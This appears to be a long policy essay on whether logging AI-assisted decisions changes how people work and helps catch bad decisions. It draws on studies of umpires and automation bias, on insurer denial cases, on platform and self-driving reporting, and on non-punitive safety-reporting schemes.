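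A cap of 3 million tokens would remove most of that waste, but it would also hurt a colleague whose useful work takes 5 million. That colleague might do the rest by hand or on a personal account. The log would show both people using 3 million tokens, with no sign that one was still padding and the other had run out.

A company can therefore learn very little from a leaderboard about how useful its staff find AI. Even if it knows that employees were tokenmaxxing, it can't tell from that what share of the total was padding. To estimate that share, it would need an independent measure of the work from before and after the leaderboard appeared, such as how much software engineers finished and how many faults it contained.

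### Umpires in front of a big screen

In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) studied how being overruled in public affected professional tennis umpires. This is a more dramatic form of exposure than having a manager read a log. From 2006, players at many top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call that a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to calculate where the ball bounced, then showed the result on a large screen in the stadium. If the result contradicted the umpire, the call was overturned.

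The study covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 from before these challenges began and 589 from after. Before, umpires got 13.9% of calls wrong on balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line. Afterwards, the error rate was about 1.1 percentage points (8%) lower. That improvement was not statistically significant once Almog and colleagues adjusted for factors such as ball speed and the stage of the tournament, so it could be due to chance.

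The evidence that umpires changed which mistakes they made is stronger. Umpires called 42.8% of balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line "in" before the challenges began and 49% afterwards, although the proportion that were actually in hardly changed. They wrongly called fewer good balls out, but their error rate on balls that landed just outside the line rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about a third.

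The two mistakes have different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player successfully challenges, the point ends as it should have. If the umpire wrongly calls it out, play stops and the players can't resume the rally from the same position. After a successful challenge, the umpire must either replay the point or award it to the challenger, and either choice can infuriate a player in front of a full stadium. Almog and colleagues estimate that the prospect of being overruled made umpires care 37% more about avoiding wrong "out" calls. That figure depends on their model of how umpires divide their attention, so it is less certain than the shift itself.

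Tennis umpires' calls on serves suggest that pressure can change people's choices even when it can't make them see better. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that mistakes on close serves rose by 22.9%, while mistakes on other close shots fell modestly. Umpires already watch the line very closely during a serve, so they may have had no extra attention to give and could mainly change how they called serves they were unsure about.

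Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions in tennis were still "way better" with Hawk-Eye because the system corrected mistakes that players challenged. That assessment applies to the final decisions, not the umpires' original calls. In a workplace, the two would differ only if someone corrected the original decision.

The study compares matches before and after a change without a proper comparison group, so something else could have altered the umpires' habits. A tennis official told the researchers that the pool of umpires had stayed stable, and their training and assessment did not change substantially. The shift in errors took more than a year to appear in full, so an evaluation that stopped after a few months would have missed much of it.

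These figures don't apply directly to decision logs, because the study measures the effect of public correction on people whose work was already on record. Hawk-Eye was already recording the study's "before" matches, and television commentators could use it to point out mistakes. From 2006, it could also overrule the umpire on the spot, in front of the players and the crowd.

Logging a claims decision usually doesn't correct a mistake when it is made. The reviewer may hear about it months later in a private meeting, or never. For any single decision, being logged is therefore probably less frightening than having a mistake shown on a stadium screen. But the tour did not use Hawk-Eye's data to assess umpires during the years of the study, whereas an employer can dismiss a reviewer based on a thousand logged decisions taken together.

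The tendency to favour the less embarrassing mistake seems more likely to carry over to other settings than the 8% improvement. A claims reviewer who fears blame for wrongful denials has a similar reason to approve doubtful claims.

### Does accountability cure over-reliance?

Almog's freelancers relied on the AI too little, but people who design AI oversight more often worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem that the system fails to flag, or to follow wrong advice.

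In a flight simulator study cited in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that holding people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. This gives little reason to expect the same benefit from a log that mainly shows how many claims a reviewer completes, because such a log holds the reviewer accountable for the amount of work done rather than how well it was done.

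The effect was less clear among professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Making pilots accountable to an experimenter may have had little effect because they already answer for their passengers' lives.

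A smaller experiment found that accountability helped when the technology was poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat with an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this gap disappeared among students who were held accountable. The finding needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

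The more recent study by Kupfer and colleagues is closer to office work. Participants chose between job applicants using a dashboard that showed an imperfect AI's assessments. One group learned that the system could make errors, another learned that they themselves were responsible for the decision, and a third received only general information. The error warning led people to check the applicants' information more thoroughly, but the responsibility message did not. Across the experiment, people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

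Being told you are responsible is different from expecting someone to examine what you did, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate the flight-simulator result. An employer does something similar, though, when it writes into a policy that "the human remains responsible" and does nothing more. On this evidence, the employer would do better to tell staff how the system goes wrong.

The design of a log may affect how people use AI as much as who reads it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The report describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a log requires a typed reason for every override but none for an acceptance, overriding takes more effort than accepting. Reviewers could then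 accept more bad advice to save typing, even if they don't fear whoever reads the log.

Accountability made some people in the older experiments rely less on faulty automation, which improved their work. Workers in Almog's experiment also relied less on AI when their use of it was visible, but rejecting its advice usually made their work worse because the AI was more accurate than any of them working alone.

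Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 claims, and the reviewer defers to the AI on 64 of them without a log but only 56 with one. Suppose also that the reviewer is no better than before at choosing which claims to override. If the AI is right in 70% of the disagreements, the log leads to about three more wrong decisions. If the AI is right in only 30%, it leads to about three fewer. The deployer would see eight extra overrides in both cases, and would have to find out who was right before calling them an improvement in human oversight.

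### Changed before the audit, changed back after

Experiments like these show how one kind of exposure affects one task. To learn what happens in ordinary organizations, Chappidi and colleagues asked the 100 people in their survey what changed after their employers began keeping records about algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that the record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those 58 called the change positive. Only 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour, while 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

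Some changes were what a regulator would hope for. One respondent said staff had become "more careful" in recording orders and customer details. Others described colleagues as less active or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Nearly half of the respondents (47%) said their organization used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, so employees had a reason to care what the records contained.

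One respondent described people making mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then "reverting them back after audits are done". This is a clear account of metric gaming, but it is one person's report, and the respondent doesn't say whether the information concerned AI-assisted decisions.

Employees also avoid record-keeping for more innocent reasons. One respondent said that some colleagues did so because they weren't skilled with the technology. Another said that evasion had been a big problem at first but that only some people still tried it. A deployer that treated every missing entry as concealment would punish some people who needed training.

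The survey can't establish how common any of this is. People who join an online recruitment panel may differ from their colleagues, and those who build or manage a record-keeping system may view it more favourably than those whose work it records. Even with a random sample of 100, the plausible range around the 22% figure would be about 15% to 31%.

These figures give the share of respondents who had noticed employees changing or resisting, which is different from the share of employees who did so. In a company of 1,000 people, one well-known evader would be enough for a respondent to answer yes, but a respondent might answer no if 50 people had evaded the records without being noticed.

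The favourable answers also need careful interpretation. The improvements that respondents listed in their own words were mainly greater compliance, employee wellbeing and efficiency. These gains are worth having, but they are different from better decisions, and the survey had no independent measure of decision quality. The survey is good evidence that both cooperation and evasion occur, but weak evidence about which is more common or what the overall effect is.

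### Do staff move to tools the employer can't see?

If an employer logs every prompt to its approved chatbot, staff might use a personal account instead. The employer would then have no record of that use and might also lose control of confidential information. Banks discovered this kind of displacement when their employees sent business messages from their own phones.

Almog's results suggest that people have a reason to hide their reliance on AI, because they expect to be penalized for it. He cites a study in which students understated their AI use in a university survey to make a good impression. He also cites research by Deivy Houeix, which found that the visibility of payment data slowed the spread of digital payments in Senegal's taxi industry. Taxi drivers and chatbot users are very different, but the finding suggests that people may avoid a useful technology when it leaves a record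 that someone else can use.

Almog's freelancers could also have displaced their AI use by showing a picture to another AI before giving their first answer, which the specialist would have counted as their own. If many of those whose reliance was visible had done this successfully, their first answers should have become noticeably more accurate, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because uploading 50 pictures would have been tedious and another AI might have struggled with the blur.

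Surveys of how many people use unapproved AI tools can't show whether monitoring causes that use. Staff may prefer a personal chatbot because it is better than the approved one, because they already pay for it, or because their employer hasn't approved any. Companies that monitor closely may also have the strictest approval rules, which would lead to more unapproved use even if nobody minded the monitoring. People who understate their AI use in an anonymous university survey will probably also understate their rule-breaking in a company survey.

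A sound test would give every team the same approved tool and switch on detailed logging for a randomly chosen subset. Researchers would compare unapproved AI use between logged and unlogged teams, using network records for company computers and an anonymous survey for personal phones. Each team would have to know whether it was being logged, since people can't avoid a record they don't know about. Researchers could also usefully vary what managers did with the logs. If staff moved to personal accounts only when managers ranked them by AI use, the employer could stop the ranking without giving up the logs.

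## Do AI decision logs help anyone catch bad decisions?

Logs can expose bad decisions even when operators avoid logging or change their behaviour to look good in the records. The best evidence comes from American health insurers, whose internal figures suggested that people barely reviewed some of the denials they signed. The insurers collected those figures for their own use, and journalists, Senate investigators and patients' lawyers had to get hold of them.

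### 300,000 denials in a hundred hours

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has long used software called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for certain low-cost tests and treatments. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, one of its doctors has to sign the denial.

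In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that internal documents showed Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took "all of 10 seconds".

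Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. Its managers could therefore see how quick the reviews were well before reporters could, and they seem to have treated the figures as a measure of output.

Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment, covers only about 50 procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If that rate held during the two months in the documents, PxDx handled about five million claims. Cigna also said that nobody is refused care, because the check happens after treatment, and that the process involves no AI or algorithms. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argued that its doctors could work efficiently because they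 relied on coverage policies based on published research.

The speed of a denial is much better evidence of whether a doctor examined the claim than of whether the denial was right. If a plan doesn't cover a chemical peel for a patient's diagnosis, spending an hour on the file won't change the decision. But some of the denials were wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed twice, and seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been justified.

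Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denied claim. Suppose it denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 win. At least 40 denials were wrong, but the 950 that nobody appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% success rate may not apply to the rest. Someone would have to read a random sample of those files to estimate how many denials were wrong.

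Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states and that the chair of a congressional committee had written to Cigna. Patients also sued in California, where a federal judge dismissed part of their case in March 2025 but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and broken state unfair competition law. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The patients planned to ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. The 1.2-second figure quickly drew scrutiny, but more than three years later no court had decided whether the reviews were adequate.

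### A stay of 16.6 days

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, went into a Wisconsin nursing home. An algorithm called nH Predict compared her with similar patients in a database of six million and estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The health news site STAT reported her case in 2023, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

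NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, told STAT that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage. That is hard to reconcile with Walter's file, in which a naviHealth doctor cited the 16.6 days while arguing that she no longer qualified. Her case depended on a written record that patients rarely see. A lawyer who represents such patients said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint.

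STAT also learned that naviHealth gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days and later tightened it to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* adds that the target applied overall and that staff who strayed from the predictions risked dismissal.

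Suppose nH Predict forecasts an average stay of 15 days for 1,000 patients, or 15,000 days in all. A 1% margin allows 150 extra days, which fifteen patients who each need ten days more than predicted would use up unless others leave early. The target is more damaging evidence than actual stays close to the predicted total, because the target gave staff a reason to match the prediction. Close totals wouldn't prove that anyone was deferring to the algorithm, since an accurate algorithm would produce the same result.

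UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its overall refusal rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. An overall rate can hide such a change when few requests are for this kind of care. If they made up 2 in every 100 requests, a 14-point rise in their refusal rate would add only about 0.3 points to the overall rate.

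These figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the rise. They cover requests for advance approval, whereas Walter's insurer cut short a stay that had already begun. The timing of naviHealth's involvement is also unclear. Senate staff call 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed nursing-home requests for UnitedHealthcare, but the company says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019.

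The subcommittee also obtained minutes about a different UnitedHealthcare model for sorting requests. Early tests had produced "faster handle times" and more denials. The explanation in the minutes for the added denials was that the original reviewers had missed evidence. That may be true, but rushed reviewers could also produce both results, and only someone who reread the denied requests could tell which explanation was right.

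UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition* (2026), filed in a class action by patients in Minnesota, that only doctors deny coverage and that they do so without relying on the algorithm nH Predict. Other staff, called care coordinators, use the tool to plan discharges and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. A log of final decisions could therefore show a doctor's name and no mention of nH Predict, even if its prediction had determined when the patient's case came up for review.

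Most of the patients' original claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The incentives of the people using the company's nH Predict software matter more to that question than the software's formula. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the patients access to documents on how the company designed and used nH Predict, records of its internal AI Review Board, and coordinators' performance and disciplinary records back to 2017 (*Order*, 2026). The court refused them the source code and underlying data.

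In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In August, the patients were also opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

### The crash data Tesla couldn't find

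*Benavides v. Tesla*, which has already reached a verdict, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV.

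A Tesla recorded the moments before a collision and sent the data to the company within minutes. Tesla later said it couldn't find the data. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the crash had recovered it from the car's computer, along with signs that Tesla had received a copy. Tesla then located its copy. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

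Both sides used the vehicle data. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the obstacles and failed to respond properly. Tesla stressed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

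The jury heard about Tesla's marketing of Autopilot as well as the recovered data, so nobody can say how much the data added to the damages. Still, the plaintiffs would have had much less to show the jury if the only surviving copy had been on Tesla's servers. A deployer or provider that holds the only copy of a log controls whether anyone else finds it.

### Millions of reasons for removing a post

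In the insurance and Tesla cases, outsiders had to fight for a company's records. Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has instead required the largest online platforms to send an entry to a public database whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. Each entry states the reason and whether the platform used automation. The database doesn't include the post itself, so a reader usually can't tell whether the decision was right.

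Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the entries with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. For instance, X's entries recorded no use of automation, although its transparency report described automated enforcement.

The categories were also vague. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 156 million entries and found that one of the most common reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the "scope of the platform service", which could mean almost anything. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and found that platforms nearly always cited their own terms of service and rarely said a post was illegal.

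Platforms may be citing house rules instead of the law for strategic reasons. A platform that calls a post illegal has to name the law and may have to defend its reading of it, while citing a breach of house rules commits it to much less. But house rules usually forbid more than the law does, so a moderator who checks them first may never need to consider the law. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need to see a sample of the posts and judge how many were plainly illegal.

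The database let outsiders discover that the reporting was poor, which is useful in itself. The European Commission revised the categories in 2025 to match new templates for transparency reports. This should make platforms easier to compare, but readers will still need to see the removed posts to find wrongful removals.

### What counts as a disengagement?

Since the mid-2010s, California has asked companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails, or when safety requires the human test driver to take over. Companies decide for themselves whether safety required a takeover.

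Google's first report covered about 424,000 miles and listed 341 disengagements. Its drivers had taken control many thousands of times, but Google considered most of these routine and used computer simulations to help judge which ones mattered. This is a sensible way to study safety, but it made the published number depend on the company's own software and judgment.

Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement can matter. In the year to November 2018, Apple reported 69,510 disengagements over 79,745 miles. In July of that year it began counting only "important" ones, and it recorded 28 over the next 56,135 miles. Its reported rate fell from about three per mile to about one every 2,000 miles. The cars may also have improved, but no plausible improvement in a few months would explain a drop that large.

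For much of its testing, Tesla classed its "Full Self-Driving" software as driver assistance and so avoided having to report how often drivers intervened. Journalists also ranked companies by miles per disengagement, so a company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would look worse than one whose drivers waited.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles began rewriting these rules in 2025. Its new approach replaces the annual disengagement count with reports on specific system failures and on events such as hard braking and cars getting stuck in the road. Sensors can detect hard braking against a fixed threshold, so companies have less room to decide what counts, though they can still choose to drive on easy roads.

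### When a log is worth reading

| Record | Who read it | Could the company easily shape it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's review speeds | Managers, then reporters | Not easily: it counted claims and time | Investigations and lawsuits |
| Stays compared with nH Predict's estimates | Managers, then reporters | Not the days themselves, though staff could shorten stays | A Senate inquiry and a lawsuit |
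| Tesla's crash data | The plaintiffs' expert | Not easily, but Tesla held one of the copies | A $243 million verdict |
| EU moderation database | Mostly researchers | Yes, through vague categories | Revised categories |
| California disengagements | Regulators and journalists | Yes, through the definition | Press rankings and new rules |

A log helps catch bad decisions only if somebody reads it, preferably somebody who wants to find mistakes. Cigna's managers had the same figures as the reporters but apparently read them for a different purpose. An insurer will learn more by asking its auditors to look for denials signed in under ten seconds than by using the same timestamps to praise its fastest reviewers.

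The fields also have to be hard to fill with boilerplate. A reviewer can paste "does not meet policy criteria" into 50,000 entries, and an AI system could now word each one differently. A plausible history of which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, is much harder to fake. Reviewers can still manipulate these measurements, so it helps to compare them with something reviewers don't control, such as the results of appeals.

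Someone must also act on a finding, even if only by sending a warning like the email that prevented most repeat snooping in the hospital trial. Researchers published the inconsistencies in X's entries but couldn't force the platform to correct its reports, whereas a regulator could demand corrections and fine a platform that refused.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and the cases where logs helped became known because they led to scandals or lawsuits. Other companies may have logs that meet all three conditions and use them to catch mistakes every week without making them public, while some may have good logs and attentive auditors but still catch nothing.

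### Reading 1% of a million entries

If an insurer logs a million AI-assisted decisions a year, an auditor who spends three minutes on each entry needs 500 hours to read a random sample of 10,000, or 1%. The auditor is more likely to see common kinds of failure than rare ones.

| Bad decisions among the million | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
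| 20 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

The chance in the last column is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of bad decisions, because each one has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 rare failures would have to read about 140,000 entries, which would take 7,000 hours. Even then, the auditor might dismiss a single strange case among 140,000 as a fluke.

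A small sample of logged decisions can reveal a common problem. If nearly all of Cigna's PxDx denials took a second or two, a regulator with access to the timestamps could have seen the pattern in ten denials. A rare failure, such as a model that misreads one unusual diagnosis, requires a different method.

Software can read every entry in a log and pick out the ones an auditor should check. Suppose 20 of a million decisions are bad, and a program flags 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag 18 bad decisions and about 10,000 good ones. At three minutes each, reading them all would take an auditor roughly 500 hours. The auditor could expect to see 18 bad decisions, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of the same size. But only about one flag in 560 is correct, and an auditor worn down by false alarms may start dismissing flags too quickly.

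The program also needs criteria for identifying a bad decision. It can easily find an approval made in nine seconds, but it may miss a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, or accept a well-written reason that has nothing to do with the case. It therefore makes sense for auditors to keep reading some entries at random. And no program can search records that a deployer has deleted, such as the AI-written first drafts of police reports.

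Automated reading makes it realistic for regulators to check whole logs, much as software has helped researchers find undocumented stops in New York police footage. The same tools could also pick out trends that averages hide. The Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that Medicare collect insurers' refusal rates separately for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump. Spotting a jump takes only simple statistics, but someone must first require insurers to report the data. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) was still writing to UnitedHealthcare about the insurer's refusals of care after hospital stays.

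The main change for plaintiffs is that searching records costs less. Reading the 2.1 million pages in the Cigna case at a minute each would take 35,000 hours. The two sides agreed to use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts which of the rest are relevant. American judges weigh the burden of producing evidence against its likely value, so cheaper searches should make it harder for a company to argue that a request for its whole log is unreasonable. Cheaper searches also make the log riskier for the company to keep, which strengthens its incentive to record less.

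Deployers can use the same methods, though not always to correct mistakes. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to find its wrongful denials and reverse them before anyone complained. It could also use them to approve claims only for patients likely to appeal. Its appeal statistics would improve in both cases.

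## Which rules for AI logs reduce the distortion?

Deployers and lawmakers could promise not to use some of the data in AI logs to punish the people recorded in them. American regulators made a similar promise about flight data. Airliners record many details of every flight, and pilots feared that regulators would use the recordings to punish them. Deployers and lawmakers could also limit who can read an AI log and for how long, or change how managers judge the people in it.

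### Records that regulators agree not to punish

Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, an airline analyses data from routine flights to find problems, such as planes descending too steeply towards one airport, before they cause an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the terms in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). Except for criminal or deliberate acts, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its staff. In return, the airline must send the FAA summary statistics and tell it about any corrective action. Data on individual flights stay with the airline.

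The promise covers only the data. If the statistics suggest trouble at one airport, the FAA can still send inspectors there and punish violations they see for themselves. It can also withdraw its approval from an airline that ignores a problem.

A rule like this should make organizations more willing to record and staff less afraid of being recorded. Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would leave the programme if they had no legal protection. When the FAA proposed to keep using the data to order corrections, most commenters objected, and the FAA dropped the proposal. But people who want protection have good reason to make such threats, and twelve airlines had set up programmes before the rule took effect.

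Another scheme covers mistakes that people report themselves. For example, a pilot who accidentally flies 400 feet above the assigned altitude can send a report to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA stamps the strip that carries the pilot's name, returns it and keeps no copy. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or incompetence, and it doesn't apply to anyone with a violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

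The best evidence that protection affects reporting comes from Denmark, where freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports in 1997. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) states that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 a new law made the reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Pilots' reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The law also made reporting compulsory, which could explain much of the rise. The earlier fall is better evidence because it happened before that requirement existed.

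Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near-collision on a runway in 1998. The court did not punish them, but according to Moxon, controllers filed 50% fewer incident reports afterwards.

More reports don't necessarily mean safer flights. In Denmark, reports of private pilots straying onto runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The authority had traced the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout and had run a safety campaign, so pilots may have strayed onto runways less often. But the figures would also change if pilots became more or less willing to report.

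Railways offer a better test because a derailment is hard to hide. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) funds a confidential system through which American railway workers can report close calls without fear of discipline. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) found fewer derailments at three of four pilot sites. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. Because there were only four sites, and all had agreed to take part, the evaluation can't rule out other causes, such as better managers.

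Protection also can't make an organization fix problems well. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, classified the railways' corrective actions and found that 43.5% were administrative or organizational, while only 15.5% were engineering changes. They also found that confidentiality was weaker at small railways. A claims department with six reviewers would probably have the same problem, since everyone could guess who had reported a fault. Most railways have not joined the system. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 23 participants among nearly 800 railways.

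### When protection goes too far

In January 2006, an engine killed a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, who was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine at high power. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for protection under a programme in which airline employees report their own violations, and a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives granted it. The FAA's representative had once flown for the same airline.

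The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) criticized the decision to protect the pilots' report, which was unlikely to reveal anything new because the authorities investigate every accident anyway. The inspectors couldn't find out how many other accidents had entered the programme because the airlines' confidentiality terms kept them from seeing the data. They also found that airlines reported the same problems and remedies quarter after quarter.

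The programme could also fail in the opposite direction, as when pilots at several airlines left it because of disputes over what happened to people who reported. Many pilots regarded extra training as a punishment, although the FAA saw it as a way to fix the problem.

Similar protection for AI logs would need to exclude serious harm and deliberate misconduct, and an outside auditor would need to be able to check how the deployer applied those exclusions. Someone would also have to measure the results. GAO found that the FAA had not evaluated whether its wider policy of favouring correction of violations over punishment made flying safer.

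### What an injured patient can still see

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can prepare a confidential analysis of its errors and send it to a patient safety organization, a specialist body that looks for patterns across hospitals. The analysis is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it. A judge can release it for a criminal case, but only after privately confirming that it contains important evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

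One objection is that this hides evidence from the people who most need it. If an insurer with a similar privilege found that its AI system couldn't read scanned letters and had wrongly denied 600 claims, the patients might never hear about it.

Defenders of the privilege reply that it doesn't cover the original records. The Act doesn't protect medical records, bills or anything else a hospital keeps separately from its safety analysis, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, the Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a hospital couldn't use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

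Applied to AI, this would leave the patient's lawyer with the log entry, the scanned letter and the minutes that set the daily target. An expert could repeat the insurer's analysis from a larger set of entries, and software has made that cheaper. The reply is therefore fairly strong for a patient who has already sued, but it does little for the other 599, who have no reason to suspect a fault. Lawmakers could require the insurer to reopen their claims and tell them why, while protecting the internal discussion of how the fault went unnoticed.

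The aviation rule differs in that it can protect an original record as well as later analysis, because an airline can include data from its compulsory flight recorder in the protected programme. But the rule restrains only the FAA. AVweb's *FOQA* lists discovery in civil lawsuits as a separate worry for airlines.

Researchers haven't established whether the hospital privilege prevents injuries. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of hospitals that chose to take part.

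The privilege gives an insurer less reason to fear reading its log, but no new reason to keep one, because the entries can still help a patient win. Lawmakers who want insurers to both keep logs and read them would have to combine the privilege with a duty to log, much as Denmark combined confidentiality with compulsory reporting.

### Who may read it, and until when

A deployer can limit access to its logs by purpose. For example, it could let auditors open individual entries to look for wrong decisions but forbid supervisors from using them when setting bonuses. This should reduce metric gaming and the fear of looking bad. The most relevant evidence is Almog's experiment, in which freelancers made better use of an AI's advice when the person evaluating them couldn't see how often they took it.

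Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records to monitor workers. Many organizations use their records this way, but only 18% of the people Chappidi and colleagues surveyed agreed that reuse of the data was a concern.

Outsiders can still see part of a log when access to it is limited. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose different views of the same source record. An auditor would see which policy and permissions applied, while an affected person would see what the system did to them, who was responsible and how to get it corrected. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only one clearly described a way to challenge those actions.

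Limiting access to the log means a supervisor may miss a careless reviewer. Auditors therefore need a way to refer serious cases, and staff need to see the auditors act, since snooping in the hospital trial stopped only when somebody visibly responded to the log. The deployer should also record who opens the log, or staff will have little reason to believe that access is limited.

A fixed retention schedule mainly prevents people from deleting records selectively. It has to keep records until the disputes they might help settle are over. Nick van Terheyden won his appeal against Cigna when an outside reviewer ruled seven months after his vitamin D test. An insurer that kept log entries for only six months, the minimum in the European AI Act, could have deleted his before that ruling. Longer retention reduces privacy and gives lawyers more records to demand.

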